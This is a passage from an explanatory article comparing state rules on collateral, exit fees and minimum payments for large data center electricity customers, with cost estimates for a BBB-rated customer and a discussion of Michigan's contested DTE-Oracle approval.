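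State regulators approved 29 of these tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, Utility Dive reported from the same database. The pace has not slowed since. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports 264 filings by August 17, although a utility can make several filings for one tariff. Oklahoma passed a law in May that requires electric suppliers to write separate terms for customers such as data centers, and Tennessee and South Dakota passed laws this year to keep data center costs off other customers' bills, according to Clean Energy Group (2026). The July figure of 24 is therefore best treated as a minimum.

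### The four main tools

The first protection is a long contract. *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting* (Navarro and Knoll, 2026), a paper for the national association of utility regulators, gives a range of 5 to 20 years. *Large Load Policy Guide* (Whited, Cherry and Schadler, 2026) advised New Mexico's regulator to require 15 to 20 years.

A long contract doesn't protect other customers if a data center can sign it and then use very little power, so most tariffs also set a minimum payment. With an 80 percent minimum, a data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 300 still pays demand charges on 800.

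Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, charges customers that leave early an exit fee equal to the minimum monthly bills for the rest of the contract. If the minimum were $10 million a month, a customer that left ten years into a 15-year contract would owe $600 million.

Security is for the customer that owes the $600 million and doesn't have it.

### Pennsylvania, Ohio and Missouri

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission adopted a model tariff on April 30, 2026, a week after Wisconsin's vote. Utilities can use it as guidance when they write their own tariffs, but it does not bind any customer by itself. The model tariff in the commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026) covers single customers of 50 megawatts or more and groups of neighboring sites that together reach 100 megawatts.

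Under the model, security must cover the grid equipment that the utility builds for the customer, plus the customer's share of wider grid upgrades that mainly benefit that customer. The utility returns the security in stages as the customer pays for the equipment and its demand grows. No customer is exempt, but a parent company can guarantee the full amount if it has ratings of at least A- and A3 and liquidity of more than ten times the security. Other customers must provide cash or a letter of credit.

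According to Global Trade Review, data center companies usually provide a parent guarantee if they are financially strong and a bank letter of credit if they are weaker. Wisconsin is more lenient with strong companies and requires neither from them.

The utility AEP Ohio has a binding tariff for data centers larger than 25 megawatts. According to Whited and colleagues, a customer must provide security equal to half of its minimum charges over the contract, unless it has credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and cash of more than ten times that amount. They list a payment guarantee as one way to comply but do not say how financially strong the guarantor must be. Maryland legislators considered nearly the same formula in 2025, but the bill died in committee, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026).

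In Missouri, the Public Service Commission's *Staff Recommendation* (2025) for the utility Ameren would require security at least equal to the customer's termination fees, with no exemption for a good credit rating. It would let the commission decide which forms of security are acceptable. This was only a staff proposal, which the commission was free to change or reject. The printed threshold is 25 kilowatts, about what a small shop might use, but other clauses make clear that the staff meant 25 megawatts.

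| | Status | Size threshold | Security | Exemption | Parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (We Energies) | Binding | 100 MW | Full book value of dedicated plants | A- and A3, plus a net worth or liquidity test | Oracle needed a waiver, which it did not get |
| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | Binding | 25 MW | Half of minimum charges over the contract | A- and A3, plus cash above 10 times the security | Possible, but standard for guarantor unclear |
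| Pennsylvania | Model | 50 MW, or 100 MW for a group | Cost of grid equipment and upgrades | None | Only from a guarantor with A- and A3 and liquidity above 10 times the security |
| Missouri (Ameren) | Staff proposal | 25 MW | At least the termination fees | None | Left to the commission |
| Michigan (DTE and Oracle) | Binding contracts | None; negotiated for one customer | Secret | Secret | Secret |

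Julia Robin of Oracle called Wisconsin's tariff "one of the most stringent, if not the most stringent," she had seen. Latitude Media, which tracks collateral terms nationwide, found stricter terms elsewhere. The table suggests that Robin was wrong about the rating requirement, which is the same in Ohio and Pennsylvania, but that her claim was better supported on the amount of collateral.

### What a BBB- customer would owe for 1 gigawatt

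A customer that needs 1 gigawatt and has Oracle's current S&P rating, BBB-, would fail every rating test in the table if its parent company were no stronger. The amount it would owe would depend mostly on whether the utility builds power plants for it.

**Wisconsin.** Oracle's estimate implies that each gigawatt would require about $5.4 billion of plants and dedicated lines. The customer would have to cover the full book value of those assets with cash or a letter of credit.

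At the charges the staff has proposed in Missouri, a 1-gigawatt customer at the start of ten years of full service would have to post about $4 billion. Generation and transmission capacity would be charged at $21.39 per kilowatt a month, or $257 million a year. A fixed contribution of 23.4 percent on those charges adds $60 million, and a similar contribution on energy adds about $84 million if the data center runs at 80 percent of its capacity on average. The total is about $400 million a year. This leaves out the charge for local equipment and anything owed for the years when demand is still growing.

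In Pennsylvania, the amount of security a customer owes depends on the site. The Michigan utility DTE expects to spend more than $500 million on substations and transmission for Oracle's 1.4-gigawatt campus, or about $360 million per gigawatt. The new power line for Port Washington, including the system that stabilizes the grid, would cost about $2 billion per gigawatt. A Pennsylvania customer with similar needs could owe from about $400 million to $2 billion, depending on how much of the work counted toward its security.

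AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not build power plants for these customers. As a rough guide, at Missouri's proposed transmission charge of $4.79 per kilowatt a month, a 1-gigawatt customer would pay $57 million a year. If the customer had to pay at least 85 percent of that each year under a 12-year contract, its minimum payments would total $586 million, and it would have to post collateral for half of that, about $290 million. AEP Ohio's actual charges could be quite different.

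| Rule | Would the BBB- customer have to post security? | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Yes | $5.4 billion |
| Missouri staff proposal | Yes | $4 billion |
| Pennsylvania model | Yes | $0.4 billion to $2 billion |
| Ohio | Yes, possibly as a guarantee | $0.3 billion |
| Michigan | Depends on the contract | Secret |

In Ohio and Pennsylvania, where the amounts are low, independent companies own most power plants and lose money if a data center leaves. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, told its regulator that the risk of stranded costs is "fundamentally different" where the utility must also build the generation. We Energies builds the plants itself, so Wisconsin has to protect its customers from a much larger cost.

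### Oracle's power contracts in Michigan

Michigan offers the closest comparison because Oracle is the customer there too. The campus is the one in Saline Township whose $14 billion of construction debt depends on Oracle's rent. (The Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* lists it as a $7 billion project, a number that has nothing to do with the $7 billion of security in Wisconsin.)

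DTE had no data center tariff, so it negotiated two 19-year special contracts and asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve them. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the deal, says the campus would add more than 10 percent to DTE's peak demand and could add more than 25 percent to its electricity sales.

The commission approved the contracts in December 2025, 48 days after it received them. Most major cases take about ten months. The commission decided *ex parte*, without a hearing in which other parties could demand documents, call experts and question DTE's witnesses. The state's attorney general, industrial customers and several environmental and consumer groups had asked for a hearing.

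DTE blacked out much of the public version, including the amount and form of Oracle's security. Readers in Michigan therefore cannot tell whether Oracle gave DTE cash, a bank's promise or only its own promise. In Wisconsin, readers can estimate what Oracle owes from a published formula.

#### The conditions

The commission's most important condition was that the data center, Oracle and DTE, rather than DTE's other customers, bear the project's costs and financial risks. DTE also had to propose a data center tariff within 90 days, with a full hearing, and analyze in its next rate case how to divide costs among its customers.

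On paper, Michigan's first condition protects customers in a way that Wisconsin's tariff does not, because DTE would have to pay whatever Oracle could not. This seems to be what Steven Kihm had urged Wisconsin's commission to do, which was to make shareholders absorb any cost left by a failed data center.

If Oracle failed, DTE would have every reason to argue that some of the equipment served other customers and that they should pay for it. This protection would then work only if a future commission refused. Collateral is easier to enforce because the utility already holds it.

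#### The objections and the commission's position

In their opening brief, described in Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval of DTE’s Oracle Data Center*, the opponents asked the Michigan Court of Appeals to overturn the approval. They argue that the contracts commit DTE to more than $500 million of new substations and transmission lines, and that DTE can recover much of the cost through rates. They also argue that the commission relied on confidential contracts and financial analyses that are not in the record, so neither the public nor a court can review them properly.

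Bryan Smigielski of the Sierra Club, one of the groups that appealed, objected that a project of this size had "barely investment grade backing". That description has been accurate since the July downgrade.

According to its opponents, the commission considered a hearing unnecessary. Its members and staff had examined the material that the public could not see, accepted DTE's claim that the project would not raise costs for existing customers, and found Oracle's financial guarantees adequate. The conditions would protect customers if either judgment proved wrong, and later cases would settle how to divide the costs.

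This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the commission ignored the risk, but a weaker one to the charge of secrecy. The commission's staff may have checked the guarantees carefully, but they could still have missed things that an opposing expert would find. In Wisconsin, the Citizens Utility Board's expert publicly criticized We Energies' proposed exemption, and the commission there then tightened it, whereas nobody in Michigan could challenge the guarantees in public.

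The commission would also have had little need for the conditions if it had been certain of the claim that the project would not raise other customers' costs.

The appeal still appears to be pending as of early December 2026. If the court ordered a full hearing, Oracle's security could become public, and the commission would have to judge it again after a downgrade.

### Strict or loose?

Strict security requirements protect other customers, and the data center pays for that protection, at least at first. Whited and colleagues recommend security large enough to cover all the costs a utility would not otherwise recover, preferably in cash or letters of credit. They warn that exempting customers with high credit ratings gives less protection.

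Like Kihm, PECO, the utility that serves Philadelphia, warned Pennsylvania's regulator that a strong customer's credit can weaken, and that the utility might then have to sue for its money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, questioned how much protection a parent company's guarantee provides.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that heavy security early in a project, before the utility has spent much, can shut out developers who are still obtaining land and permits. It wanted security to cover only a share of the money at risk and to shrink as the customer paid its bills. Constellation, a large power producer, supported security as a way to discourage speculative projects but warned that too much would also discourage serious ones.

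The coalition's complaint about timing hardly applies to Wisconsin, where the required collateral grows only as the utility builds. Its argument for partial coverage is harder to accept when a utility builds plants for one customer. If We Energies had to hold collateral for only half of $5.4 billion, recovering the other $2.7 billion would depend on the customer staying in business or on finding another buyer for the power.

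Partial coverage makes more sense for equipment that others are likely to need anyway. New users will probably need a substation next to a growing city, but they might not need several gigawatts of gas plants in an AI slump.

### Have strict rules driven projects away?

Oracle warned that Wisconsin's rule would send investment to other states. There is some support for such warnings in Ohio, where AEP Ohio's forecast of demand from large customers fell from 30 gigawatts to 13 after its tariff took effect, Utility Dive reported.

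Many of the 17 gigawatts of requests that disappeared may never have been serious, so those data centers did not necessarily move elsewhere. Developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project, then build it in one place, and a request costs little until the utility requires a long contract and security. In Texas, data centers already in service used on average only 49.8 percent of the power they had originally requested, according to Navarro and Knoll. If Ohio's tariff mostly removed duplicates and unlikely projects, it saved AEP Ohio from building for customers who would never have arrived. The forecast cannot show how many real projects Ohio also lost.

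Wisconsin has lost projects too, but the known reasons are different. CROWE (2026), a University of Wisconsin center that studies the state's economy, listed the major proposals as of July. The village of DeForest had refused to annex land for a $12 billion campus, and Microsoft had withdrawn from Caledonia. Another $9.6 billion of projects were pending or paused. CROWE does not attribute any of this to the tariff. Microsoft is very unlikely to have left Caledonia over collateral, since it is exempt from the requirement and is spending more than $20 billion in nearby Mount Pleasant.

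Developers cancel projects for many reasons unrelated to electricity rules. Navarro and Knoll cite a 30-building proposal near Phoenix that the developer Tract abandoned after local opposition and problems with water and permits.

There appears to be no public evidence that a collateral requirement has driven a specific data center from one state to another. Such moves could go unreported, since a company that rejects a state early has no reason to announce it. As more states adopt similar terms, companies also have fewer places where they can avoid them.

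The cost of posting collateral would probably rarely decide where a company like Oracle builds. At the 1.4 percent fee that Oracle expected, a letter of credit for a 1-gigawatt campus would cost about $76 million a year for $5.4 billion of collateral, or $5 million for $360 million, the low end of the Pennsylvania range. The difference is about $71 million a year. OpenAI's contract is worth about $60 billion a year. If that covers the 4.5 gigawatts the companies announced, each gigawatt brings Oracle about $13 billion of revenue a year, or $36 million a day. Moving to Pennsylvania would therefore not be worth the savings in bank fees if it delayed the campus by even a week.

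A smaller developer that cannot get such a large letter of credit might still be able to build in Ohio or Pennsylvania, but could not build in Wisconsin under We Energies' terms. Such a developer is also the customer most likely to leave a utility with a power plant that hasn't been paid for.
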